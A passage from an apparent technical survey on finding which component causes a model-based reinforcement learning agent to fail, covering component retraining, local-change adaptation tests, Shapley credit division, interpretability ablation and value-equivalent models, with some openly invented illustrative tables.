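The experimenter takes an agent that fails after some change, such as a new maze or a slippery floor, and collects data under the new conditions. They freeze every learned part except one, train that part on the new data, and test the agent on situations not in that data. They repeat this for each of the other parts, starting from the original agent each time. For comparison, they test the agent with nothing retrained and with everything retrained.

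The invented results below are for the Minipacman agent that scored 200 points on the standard maze, with 499 as the reference score.

| Part retrained | Return | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0% |
| Transition model | 215 | 5% |
| Reward predictor | 200 | 0% |
| Value function | 350 | 50% |
| Policy prior | 290 | 30% |
| All four | 380 | 60% |

Retraining only the value function on new data closes half of the gap here. Retraining everything leaves 40 per cent of it, perhaps because there were too few data or because the search is too small. The last row is not an upper bound on recovery, since an agent that relearns all its parts from a small data set can perform worse than one that relearns a single part.

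Unlike an oracle substitution, retraining can fail because the component cannot learn enough from the new data, and it can succeed because the component learns to compensate for another component's mistakes, as Talvitie's reward predictor did. When Anand and colleagues trained their agents further on new Meta-World tasks, all the components learned at once, so we cannot tell from the improvement which ones needed the new data.

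### Retraining only the dynamics

Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, trained agents in a physics simulator and moved them to real robots. A robot arm had to insert a peg or screw in a table leg, and a four-legged robot had to cross soft foam or a Teflon-covered slope. The researchers froze the encoder, the reward predictor, the value function and the policy prior, and retrained only the transition model on 15 to 30 minutes of real-world data. On a held-out run over the slope, the transition model's prediction error fell from 0.076 to 0.019. The original model had predicted that the robot's foot would grip, but the retrained one predicted the slip, so the planner chose different movements. Performance improved on all four tasks.

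They then let other parts train as well. Unfreezing the encoder made the agent lose all its performance, and unfreezing the value function made it forget much of what it had learned in the simulator. They did not unfreeze the reward predictor, because accurate reward labels are rarely available on a real robot.

The collapse with the encoder unfrozen is an example of substitution-induced shift, because the frozen parts received inputs unlike those they had trained on. Suppose the hidden state contains a number h for the distance to the nearest ghost, and the value function computes 10 + 2h, which is 16 when h = 3. If retraining the encoder together with the reward predictor doubles the scale of h, the same situation has h = 6 and a value of 22. The reward predictor has adjusted to the new scale but the frozen value function has not, so the agent may play worse even though its reward predictions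 have improved.

Freezing the encoder avoids this but limits which changes the experiment can test. If the walls change colour, a frozen encoder may discard information that the other parts need, and retraining those parts cannot recover it.

A change in physics changes the true values, so the value function's old estimates can be wrong even though unfreezing it gave a poor result. For example, a position on a slippery slope is worth less than the same position on a firm one. Levy and colleagues argue that the value function only has to rank positions correctly, for instance by preferring a peg close to the hole. They acknowledge that the frozen functions can limit performance once those functions no longer distinguish good attempts from better ones. Retraining the value function might therefore help if there were enough data to do it well.

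### How much the training procedure matters

The components differ in how much data they need. Every recorded step gives the transition model an example of what an action did. A reward predictor learns little from recordings without rewards, and a value function has to connect actions with results that may come much later. Retraining each component on the same small data set therefore favours the transition model.

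Even for the transition model, the result depends on how the experimenter uses the data. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) pretrained agents on four simulated tasks, including pushing a block and steering through a doorway between two rooms. They then changed the physics in two ways per task, for example by delaying the effect of actions or altering how objects respond to contact. Each agent has an encoder, a transition model and a reward predictor, and plans by the cross-entropy method without a value function. It retrained only the transition model while acting for 500 episodes, and received no rewards.

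Retraining helped after all eight changes. It cut the model's prediction error by 83 per cent on average and raised the mean score from 0.267 to 0.678, on a scale from 0 to 1. On six of the eight changes, the retrained agent scored close to or slightly above an agent trained from the start on 3,000 episodes of the changed physics, so it recovered around 100 per cent of the gap. This was expected, since only the physics had changed.

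They also compared several ways of choosing training examples from the same 500 episodes. The agent takes actions in blocks of five, and each example is a stretch of experience several blocks long. "Sparse" examples begin only at the start of a block, while "dense" ones begin at every step.

| Retraining of the transition model | Best score | Average score over the 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.267 |
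| Sparse examples, each used once | 0.497 | 0.368 |
| Sparse examples, repeated to match the dense training budget | 0.625 | 0.495 |
| Dense examples, each used once in order | 0.671 | 0.548 |
| Dense examples, drawn at random from all so far | 0.678 | 0.571 |

The best score is the highest of ten evaluations during retraining, so it slightly overstates the retrained agents' performance. The difference between rows is still large. Measured by the best score, an experimenter who used each sparse example once would see only about 56 per cent of the improvement that the last method achieves, and might look for a second fault that does not exist. In a separate control with the same number of updates, the best score was 0.729 when the model kept what it had learned from one episode to the next and 0.289 when it started afresh each time.

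The kind of experience matters as well as the amount. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) describes a test of this in which copies of one agent retrain only the transition model, each on 100,000 interactions that cover the environment to a different degree. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) keeps the transition model learned in simulation and trains a correction to its predictions on real data.

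### A reward that changes in one place

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test of learning from shifted data called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), based on experiments with people and animals. The environment has a goal at each end, T1 and T2, and reaching either one ends the episode. In the first phase of training, T1 pays 4 points and T2 pays 2. In the second phase, T1 pays only 1, and the agent starts every episode in a zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it sees the new reward but nothing of the rest of the environment. The experimenters then start the agent elsewhere and check whether it goes to T2, which now pays more.

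The change is local, but it reverses the best policy almost everywhere. Consider a square 12 steps from both goals, with the discount factor of 0.97 that van Seijen and colleagues used in a small grid world. Going to T1 was worth 4 × 0.97¹¹, or 2.86 points, and is now worth 0.72. Going to T2 is worth 1.43 both before and after the change. An agent with an accurate model needs to correct only one reward and then plan again. All its parts may keep learning, but only from data that cover one corner of the environment.

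The LoCA regret measures how long the agent takes to adapt once it can explore the whole environment again. The experimenters pause training at regular intervals and record the share of test episodes that reach T2 in time. If they test every 500 steps and the shares are 0, 0.5 and then 1 for every later test, the regret is 500 × 1 + 500 × 0.5 = 750 steps. An ideal model-based agent has a regret of 0 because it goes to T2 from the first test onward.

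On a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart must climb a hill, MuZero's regret was 2,240 steps in its best setting and up to 6,120 in the others, compared with 7,300 for the model-free method Sarsa(λ). MuZero therefore transferred something useful but was far from ideal. PlaNet never learned the original task, so van Seijen and colleagues could not score it. They suspect the goals were too many steps away for it.

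In the grid world, they also tested models that predict several steps ahead at once. An agent with a one-step model had a regret of 1,680, compared with 24,870 for a two-step model and 34,770 for a five-step model. A two-step model predicts where the agent will be two steps after an action, so its prediction depends on what the agent does next. Outside the zone, its predictions are still those for an agent heading for T1.

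### Outdated value targets

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible return in both phases, measured from starting points across the whole environment. In the grid world, they compared three simple agents that performed almost equally well in the first phase. The only one that adapted used a one-step model and updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step.

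Another agent had the same kind of one-step model but updated only the value of the state it was in. In the second phase it never left the zone around T1, so the values outside the zone did not change. Better transition or reward predictions would not have helped, since the agent did not use them to update those values.

Both failing model-based agents also earned less than Sarsa(λ), which did not adapt. Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected 1 point, while they mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. A higher return after a change therefore does not always mean better adaptation.

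Wan and colleagues think that a similar fault partly explains MuZero's poor result. MuZero's training targets reuse the value that the search computed when the agent originally visited a state. For the square 12 steps from T1, with a target that looks five steps ahead, the real rewards are 0 and the stored value of the later square is 3.33. The target is therefore 0.97⁵ × 3.33 = 2.86, which equals the square's old value no matter how accurate the reward predictor has become.

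An experimenter who retrained only the value function on these targets would see no improvement and might conclude that the network could not learn the new values. Rerunning the search on stored experience, as Anand and colleagues' version of MuZero does, should refresh the targets, but only if the other parts of the model are up to date. If those parts are frozen and outdated, the value function is still trained on outdated targets.

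### Old data in the replay buffer

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, a version of Dreamer, on a simulated arm that must reach one of two targets. Neither adapted. PlaNet has no value function, so outdated values cannot explain its failure. The researchers had also enlarged its search until it solved the first phase reliably. They traced both failures to the reward predictor, and ultimately to the replay buffer, which stores the past experience used to train the agent's model.

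When the agents kept the old experience, they predicted too high a reward for T1. When they cleared the buffer at the change, they predicted that reward correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else. A neural network that trains only on data from one region tends to lose accuracy in others, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted about 2.5 points for T1. That is the average of the old reward, 4, and the new reward, 1, which a predictor trained with squared error would learn from equal numbers of each. Because T2 is worth only 2 points, the agent still prefers T1. Ignoring the distance to each goal, old samples would have to make up less than a third of the data on T1 before the agent preferred T2.

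The proposed solution is a buffer that deletes the oldest sample near each new one. At the start of training, the agent learns from random behaviour which states are neighbours, by giving similar codes to states that are one action apart. Old rewards for T1 then disappear quickly, while experience from the rest of the environment stays. With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna-Q all adapted. On Mountain Car, it held about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

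For PlaNet and DreamerV2, the researchers erased outdated rewards but kept the recorded movements, which suits a change that affects only rewards. The planners and networks stayed the same, so the results are strong evidence that the agents failed because of their training data. In a small grid world, two agents with large ordinary buffers briefly came close to the best return after the change, then got worse as their older samples ran out. A single test during that brief period would have wrongly classified them as adaptive.

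The evidence covers only simple tasks where exploration is easy. Reaching a goal with the simulated arm takes about 25 actions, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that longer tasks may need a better planner too. If the physics changed, the agent would also have to update its estimate of which states are neighbours.

### Retraining only the reward predictor

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) comes closer to the protocol of retraining one component. Its agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own reward predictor, while all groups share one network for the rest of the model. The agent found three groups, one for each goal and one for everything else. When it detects an unexpected reward, it deletes that group's old data, freezes the rest of the model and retrains only that group's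 reward predictor. The value function keeps learning from the whole model's predictions.

Versions of this agent based on Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer adapted much faster than agents with the local-forgetting buffer. The comparison doesn't show how much of the speed came from freezing, because this agent also trains on equal amounts of data from each group.

Alver and colleagues then made the rewards noisy and, in a harder variant, made the zone around T1 slippery in the second phase. The results were similar, although the frozen transition model could not learn about the slipping. The agent did not need that knowledge, probably because the choice between the two goals depended mainly on the new reward. Retraining the transition model in this variant would have improved its predictions but might have added little to the return.

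### Retraining only the policy, and the cost of freezing

An agent can also retrain its policy inside a frozen model. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) does this for games that come with a written manual. Given a new game's manual and first screen, the model generates 60 imagined episodes. If the policy's average return in them is too low, the agent trains the policy for 2,000 updates, with 60 new imagined episodes for each. The same model is used to evaluate and train the policy, so an error in how it simulates the new game would affect both.

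*DreamSAC* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether a pretrained model's knowledge of physics carries over. It freezes the whole model and trains a new policy in it. Its main method instead keeps the encoder frozen and trains the dynamics and a new policy together. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) also retrains both the dynamics and the policy, with a frozen reward predictor and 2,048 policy updates for every real step. Dyna-style agents need new policy updates to benefit from better dynamics, so isolating the effect of the dynamics would require giving another agent the same number of updates in the old model.

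Freezing can also lower performance when the environment has not changed. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) stopped updating the world models of five Dyna-style agents partway through training, while the policies kept learning and collecting real experience. Returns fell for DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, and by a smaller amount for TWISTER. Simulus was unaffected, and STORM showed no steady pattern. Freezing earlier was not consistently worse.

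As a policy improves, it visits states that were rare in the model's training data. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) gives this as the reason that freezing the model harmed its agent. *Rollback* (2026) keeps retraining a robot's world model for the same reason. In its example, the model wrongly predicts that a block will stay upright when it should topple, and a search could exploit that error and count it as a success.

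If an agent does badly with a frozen model after a change in physics, part of the drop in performance may come from the freezing itself. Experimenters can estimate that part by freezing the model for the same number of steps in the original environment.

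## When component errors do not add up

The experiments so far mostly replace or retrain one part of an agent at a time. Their gains often don't add up to the gain from fixing every part, because the parts' errors don't affect performance independently. One repair may help only after another has been made, or replacing one part may change the inputs to the others.

### Eight returns for one agent

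Suppose a Minipacman agent fails on a new maze, and an experimenter can replace its transition model (T), reward predictor (R) and value function (V) with ground truth, in every combination. The returns below are invented.

| Parts replaced with the truth | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| T | 22 |
| R | 20 |
| V | 25 |
| T and R | 15 |
| T and V | 80 |
| R and V | 30 |
| T, R and V | 100 |

Most studies would run only the experiments in the first four rows, where fixing one part at a time gains 2, 0 and 5 points. These gains total 7 points, but fixing all three parts together gains 80. If we instead start from the perfect agent and put back one flawed part at a time, the return falls by 70 points for T, 20 for R and 85 for V, a total of 175.

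We can call these the first-in and last-in gains of each part. Both are correct, but the first-in gain measures the improvement from fixing a part while the others are still flawed, and the last-in gain measures the improvement from fixing it once the others are fixed.

### Interaction and shift

An interaction can occur even when every component works exactly as before. In an earlier example, errors in the transition model and the value function together raised the left corridor's score from 4 to 13, while the right corridor scored 7. Repairing only one of the two components lowers the left score to 9 or 8, which is still above 7, so the agent goes right only when both are repaired.

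When we split the error in a plan's score among the components, the reductions from replacing each component separately overlapped, so they added up to more than the total error. The separate gains in return can add up to either less or more than the gain from replacing all the components together.

Substitution-induced shift is a different problem. The untouched parts learned alongside the flawed version of the replaced part, and may depend on its flaws. Suppose a Dyna-style agent's reward predictor gives half the true reward, and its value function learned from those predictions, so its values are also half of what they should be. The agent chooses between two corridors:

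| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| True reward nearby + true value later | 6 + 4 = 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Learned reward + learned value | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| True reward + learned value | 6 + 2 = 8 | 2 + 5 = 7 |

With both flawed components, the agent correctly goes right, because halving every score leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. When the true reward replaces the learned one, the agent wrongly goes left, because the reward is now at full scale while the rest of the score is still halved.

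The states the agent visits can also shift. When a true transition model leads the agent to a part of the maze it never reached in training, the value function has to estimate the value of unfamiliar positions. Sims and colleagues' offline agents collapsed under the true dynamics for a different reason. The change removed a penalty that had been hiding a fault in how the agents learned values.

Replacing R after T lowers the return from 22 to 15. This could be due to a mismatch of scales or to an error in the learned rewards that happened to cancel an error in the values. The eight returns are not enough to distinguish these causes.

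### Dividing the credit with a Shapley average

The Shapley value is the usual way to give each part a single number. It comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's earnings among its members. A part's Shapley value is the average change in performance from replacing that part, taken over every order in which the parts could be replaced.

| Order of replacement | Gain from T | Gain from R | Gain from V |
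|---|---|---|---|
| T, R, V | 2 | −7 | 85 |
| T, V, R | 2 | 20 | 58 |
| R, T, V | −5 | 0 | 85 |
| R, V, T | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| V, T, R | 55 | 20 | 5 |
| V, R, T | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 32.3 | 6.3 | 41.3 |

Every row adds up to 80, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The general formula gives the same averages. It weights the gain from adding a part to a set of s others by s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, where n is the number of parts. With three parts, the gains from adding a part first and last each get a weight of 1/3, and the two possible gains from adding it second get 1/6 each. For T, this gives 2/3 − 5/6 + 55/6 + 70/3 = 32.3.

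The Shapley averages depend on a rule for sharing joint gains. Replacing T and V together adds 60 points, while replacing them separately adds 2 and 5, so 53 points appear only when both are replaced. The Shapley average gives half of the 53 to each. No experiment could show that half is the right share, because undoing either replacement removes all 53 points. The rule is the only one that meets a short list of fairness conditions, such as equal shares for parts with identical effects, but these conditions define a fair division and don't describe the agent.

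The shares also don't predict how much a repair will gain. T's share is 32.3, but in the table its gain is −5, 2, 55 or 70, depending on which other components are already fixed. An agent whose repairs gained 32.3, 6.3 and 41.3 points regardless of their order would have the same shares, but fixing only its transition model would gain 32.3 points instead of 2. A developer with time for two repairs should compare the returns for each pair, which are highest for T and V.

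The result also depends on how the parts are grouped. MuZero computes the next state and the reward with one function, so an experimenter might replace T and R together, leaving only two parts. Replacing V then adds 5 points if it is done first and 85 if it is done last, so V's share is the average, 45, instead of 41.3, although the value function has not changed.

### Human repairs to a captioning system

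The best-documented case of these problems in a working system is a program that captions photographs. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied its three learned components in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016). A detector lists words for what it finds in the image, a language model writes 500 likely captions from those words without seeing the image, and a reranker picks the caption that fits the image best. The researchers paid online workers to correct one component's output, fed the correction back into the system, and had other workers rate the final caption.

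They did this for 1,000 images. Workers found 57.8 per cent of the original captions satisfactory.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to be the most useful target, but the reranker was. The reranker comes last, so a better choice there reaches the output directly. However, it can't help the one-fifth of images that have no good caption among the reranker's top ten.

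Improving one component could also make the system's output worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the word, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and described a person instead. Correcting only the detector's activity words, such as "holding", lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent. This difference, measured on 1,000 images, is too small to prove harm overall, but the workers also rated the language of these captions lower, and the researchers found nonsensical captions such as a woman "holding an office".

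The three separate gains are 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points. They add up to 27.5, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything, so the repairs nearly add up on average even though they interact strongly on single images. Nushi and colleagues argue that the language model limits the gains from improving the detector. Measuring that would take a run with those two components repaired and the reranker left alone, which the five rows above don't include.

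Repairs to all three components cost $1,850, of which $900 went on the language model, the component whose repair helped least.

### Running every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination, as in the table of eight returns. It reveals interactions of any order, but each added part doubles the number of runs. Recent studies have used it on agents built from language models.

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits such agents into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, runs all four by default, and a stronger model replaces it in each of the 16 possible combinations of modules. The paper uses the resulting success rates to compute a Shapley value for each module. These values measure improvement over Llama, so a different default model could change the ranking. The benchmark has more than 1,500 tasks, so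 testing one stronger model on all of them in every combination takes over 24,000 runs.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five instruction blocks in an agent's prompt: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and 100 questions that require searching for several facts. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Instructions in the prompt | One random seed | Average of ten seeds |
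|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tool use, reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tool use, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tool use, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| All except memory | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |

In the single-seed results, reasoning and reflection each lower the score by about 0.07 when added to tool use. If their effects simply added, both together would bring it down to about 0.144. The measured score is 0.271, so the interaction is about 0.127. The same calculation on the ten-seed averages gives only 0.045. Liu also reports that adding structured reasoning to planning, tool use and reflection raised the score by 0.094, but that comparison relies on the 0.254 in the table, which fell to 0.170 over ten seeds. The finding that the complete agent does worse than tool use alone is much better supported than the individual interactions, because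 it held in eight of the ten seeds.

Tool use has a Shapley value of 0.177, and the next highest is 0.028. Part of this gap comes from how Liu removed tool use. The tool instructions include the command for submitting an answer, so an agent without them loses that command as well as its search tool. Planning has a value of −0.029, which means adding it lowered the score on average over all orders in which the components can be added.

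Liu warns against adding components one at a time and stopping when the score no longer rises. Liu says that on a set of maths problems this procedure would stop at tool use alone, with an accuracy of 0.22, and miss the best combination, which reaches 0.43. But in the paper's results, tool use with reflection scores 0.33, so the procedure would have continued. On the search questions it would stop at tool use alone, which is the best combination there.

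### How much random variation hides

Interactions are harder to measure than single gains because they combine more returns, each with its own random error. Suppose each of the eight returns in the Minipacman example has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First-in gain of V | 5 | 4.2 |
| Joint gain of T and V | 53 | 6.0 |
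| Joint gain of R and V | 5 | 6.0 |
| Extra gain when all three are true | 22 | 8.5 |
| Shapley share of V | 41.3 | 2.2 |

Only the Shapley share and the joint gain of T and V are clearly established. The share has the smallest error because it averages over all eight returns, so a paper that reports only Shapley values may look precise even though the interactions between components are uncertain.

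When the swap happens at test time, the experimenter can run the same trained agents in all eight combinations of three parts and compare each agent with itself, which cancels much of the variation. When the swap lasts throughout training, each combination needs its own training runs, so ten seeds per combination requires 80 runs for three parts and 320 for five.

A swap can also make results more variable. When Sims and colleagues gave their agents the true dynamics on the hopper's mixed recordings, the standard deviation over six runs rose from 1.0 to 32.2, so the new average of 71.5 has a standard error of about 13. The larger fall on the hopper's medium recordings is much more certain.

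### Oracles that are only partly right

Developers often can't build a perfect component, so they also need to know how much a partial improvement would help. Experimenters can find out with a graded oracle, which is correct only some of the time, by varying how often it is correct and plotting the return at each level. Nushi and colleagues suggest doing the same with human repairs by feeding only some of the workers' corrections into the system.

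In the Minipacman example, suppose the agent already uses the true V, and the simulator supplies each transition with probability p while the learned model supplies the rest. Also suppose that a plan works only if all five of its steps are right, and that the learned model always gets its steps wrong. The return is then 25 + 55p⁵.

| Share of true transitions | Return |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25 |
| 50% | 27 |
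| 75% | 38 |
| 90% | 57 |
| 100% | 80 |

Here, a model that is right three quarters of the time recovers less than a quarter of the gain from a perfect model. Testing only the perfect model could therefore lead an experimenter to overestimate the return from a modest improvement.

Sims and colleagues varied the accuracy of the whole learned model in MOPO, an offline agent that penalises uncertain predictions. They blended the model's next states and rewards with random ones to make it less accurate, and with the true ones to make it more accurate. On the walker's medium-expert recordings, MOPO did well with the learned model but failed as the blend approached the true values. When performance falls as one component gets more accurate, it is a strong sign that another component relied on the first one's errors.

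The results also depend on how the experimenter mixes ground-truth and learned predictions. Averaging the two predicted positions may put the player inside a wall, a state that neither the game nor the model would produce. Using one prediction or the other at each step avoids this in a maze, but the value function may still not have been trained on the resulting sequence of steps.

A less demanding approach is to train several models of different quality. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) varied the width of a transition model's layers from 8 to 256 units on a noisy half-cheetah task. The paper used the model only to learn rewards and trained the policy on real experience, so the model's errors could affect the policy only through the rewards. Performance rose as the model's error fell, most clearly from 8 to 16 and from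 16 to 32 units, and then levelled off. The results stop at the best model the researchers could train, so they don't show how the policy would perform with the true dynamics.

### What interpretability researchers learned from ablation

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face the same problem. To find out what a component does, they ablate it (overwrite its output) or patch in a value from another input. Both can give later layers inputs that never occur in normal use.

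Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from replacing a component's output into two effects: deletion, which is the loss of the information the component carried, and spoofing, which is the harm the replacement value does by giving later layers false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with whichever constant does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that the model must complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero, 33 per cent as much as the component's average output and 18 per cent as much as its output on another input. Most of the damage that the usual methods attribute to the component therefore came from the replacement value.

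A planner can suffer from spoofing too. Suppose an experimenter removes a value function by setting its output to 0, in a maze where a typical position is worth 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.97, an ordinary player collects about 1.4 of those points over the first five steps. If a search has followed one corridor for five steps and found a single piece of food, it scores that corridor at about 0.9. It scores an empty corridor that it has followed for one step at 0. The first corridor looks better only because the search has gone further along it. If the value function returns 10 everywhere instead, the scores are 9.5 and 9.7. A constant of 10 still gives the planner no information about which positions are good, but it doesn't penalise short searches as 0 does.

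*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a patch creates an unnatural state. Suppose a network's normal states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal position of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical position of its top point gives a point 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle, although both source points were normal. The paper also reports that three common intervention techniques, tested in real networks, all moved internal states further from the natural ones than ordinary variation would.

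Whether the shift in internal states matters depends on the later layers and on the claim the researcher wants to make. A shift that the later layers don't respond to doesn't affect the output. But Grant and colleagues build a small network in which, for one of two inputs, a patch flips the decision only by switching on a unit that is inactive for every natural input. A researcher would see the expected change in behaviour and draw the wrong conclusion about how the network normally produces its decision. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far an intervention moves the internal states and to test it in several contexts.

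They also tried to prevent the shift by training the intervention to produce states close to natural ones with the intended content. In an artificial task, this cut the distance from natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Hamrick and colleagues did something comparable in their simulator search by passing every simulated screen through the agent's own encoder, so that the value function received states of a familiar form.

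### Measuring the shift in an agent

The same measurement is possible for an agent's hidden states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, stores the average and spread of each component's ordinary outputs. After a patch, it computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the new output lies from the average relative to the usual spread in each direction, and flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged shift harmless if the patch has less than a tenth of the effect the experiment set out to explain, and pernicious otherwise.

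An experimenter could record the hidden states that a value function received in training, swap the transition model, and compute how far each new state is from the recorded ones. The threshold for a large distance should come from ordinary states that the experimenter held back. A fixed threshold of 2 would be a poor choice for a state of 100 numbers, because small deviations in every direction add up and even an ordinary state has a distance of about 10. A large distance is only a warning, because the value function may still be right about an unfamiliar state. It may also be wrong about a familiar one.

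### Retraining the remaining parts after the swap

A more direct test is to let the other parts adapt. In the example, the agent with the true T and R but its old value function scores 15. The experimenter can keep the true T and R, retrain the value function on the original training mazes, and test the agent again on the new maze. If the return rises well above 15, the old value function was probably mismatched with the true T and R. If the return stays near 15, the value function more likely lacks information about the new maze, and correcting T and R will help only once it has that information. Retraining on the new maze could fix both problems at once, so it would not show which one caused the low score.

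The test needs a control, because a value function may improve simply from more training. A copy of the agent that keeps its flawed T and R should get the same number of updates.

Retraining an agent with a ground-truth component takes more compute than swapping the component in at test time. The score also then measures what the design could achieve with better parts, rather than the performance of the agent that failed. This applies to the experiments in which Palenicek and colleagues used the true dynamics throughout training.

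## Latent models that have no true counterpart

A MuZero-style agent's hidden state does not have to describe the game, and two agents can play equally well with entirely different hidden states. The transition model therefore has no single correct output to substitute. Experimenters have to test these models indirectly, and each test relies on its own assumptions.

### Many correct models of one game

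Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined what such a model has to get right. Planning algorithms use a model to update value estimates. The new value of a state is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)],

where the policy π chooses the action and v is any function that gives each state a number. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

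Suppose a game has only two states, lamp on and lamp off. At each step the agent can eat, which earns 1 point, or wait, which earns nothing. In the real game the lamp switches at every step. The lamp also switches at every step in model A, but it never changes in model B. The values below use a discount factor of 0.97 and start with the lamp on.

| Policy | Real game and model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
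| Always eat | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Eat only when the lamp is on | 16.9 | 33.3 |

Model B predicts the next state wrongly every time, but it gives the right value for any policy that ignores the lamp. Its best policy, always eating, is also the best in the real game. If an experimenter corrected its lamp predictions, the agent would still eat at every step. A model C with a single state and no lamp would do just as well, and it would have no lamp predictions to correct. A neural network can represent the state in even more ways, because it can reorder or rescale the numbers in its hidden state as long as its other parts use the same order and scale.

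Adding policies and functions to the two sets rules out more models. Grimm and colleagues proved that when the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. But they found that models too small to represent everything led to better policies when trained for value equivalence than when trained to predict the next state.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) dropped the set of functions and required only that each policy in the chosen set have the same value in the model as in the game. Many models meet this condition for all policies at once, and the best policy in any of these models is also the best in the game. In a small maze of four rooms, one such model allowed many diagonal moves that the maze forbids, but every policy still had its correct value.

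Grimm and colleagues also connected this theory to MuZero. Under some simplifying assumptions, minimising a version of MuZero's loss also minimises the value error, but only for the policy that collects the data. Planning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the model's values are correct for all deterministic policies. If only the best policy is left out, planning can miss it. MuZero's loss therefore trains its model to be accurate about what the agent already does, while planning depends on what would happen if the agent did something else.

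### Comparing predicted and real rewards

Jinke He and colleagues measured how far this problem goes in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. (The paper's list of settings shows only ten random seeds for Breakout.)

Their main test compares real rewards with predicted ones, without examining any hidden state. It starts from a state the agent reached in the real game, runs a sequence of actions there, and adds up the discounted rewards. It then gives the same actions to the learned model and adds up the predicted rewards. In Cart Pole, for example, the agent earns 1 point per step until the pole falls. If eight pushes in one direction would topple the pole after six steps, and the model predicts a reward for all eight, the error is about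 2 points. The test evaluates the encoder, the transition model and the reward predictor together, but not the value function.

The researchers first tested the model on the policy that had collected its training data. The model was almost exactly right over short horizons, but its errors grew steadily as the horizon approached the number of steps unrolled in training, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The errors may be larger than they appear, because the measure averages signed errors over many action sequences before taking the absolute value, so overestimates can cancel underestimates. Since the model was inaccurate even for this policy, the researchers concluded that it was not fully value equivalent.

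They then ran every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, or 256 sequences per state in each game. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error, in all three games and at every stage of training they examined. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's policy became more predictable and its data therefore less varied.

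A sensible agent would avoid most of those 256 sequences, so the researchers also tested better policies. They saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to predict the rewards of the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. Early models made large errors in predicting the rewards of later, stronger policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. If a model doesn't predict higher rewards for a better policy, a longer search in that model won't find it.

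The effect was less clear in Breakout. The researchers suggest that five steps may be too short for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards, which is a general weakness of the method. For example, in a maze corridor with no food within five steps, a model that always predicts zero reward would have no error. With a horizon of 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three games and the overall trend was the same.

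### Search with the true model and no value function

The same study also let the planner search the real environment, as in the simulator experiments on larger tasks, but replaced the value function with random rollouts. These continue from the last imagined step with random actions and add up the rewards. Planning stopped after 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. The study ran this search with the learned model and the true one, each with the agent's policy prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability.

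| Model | Prior | Learned parts in use | Result |
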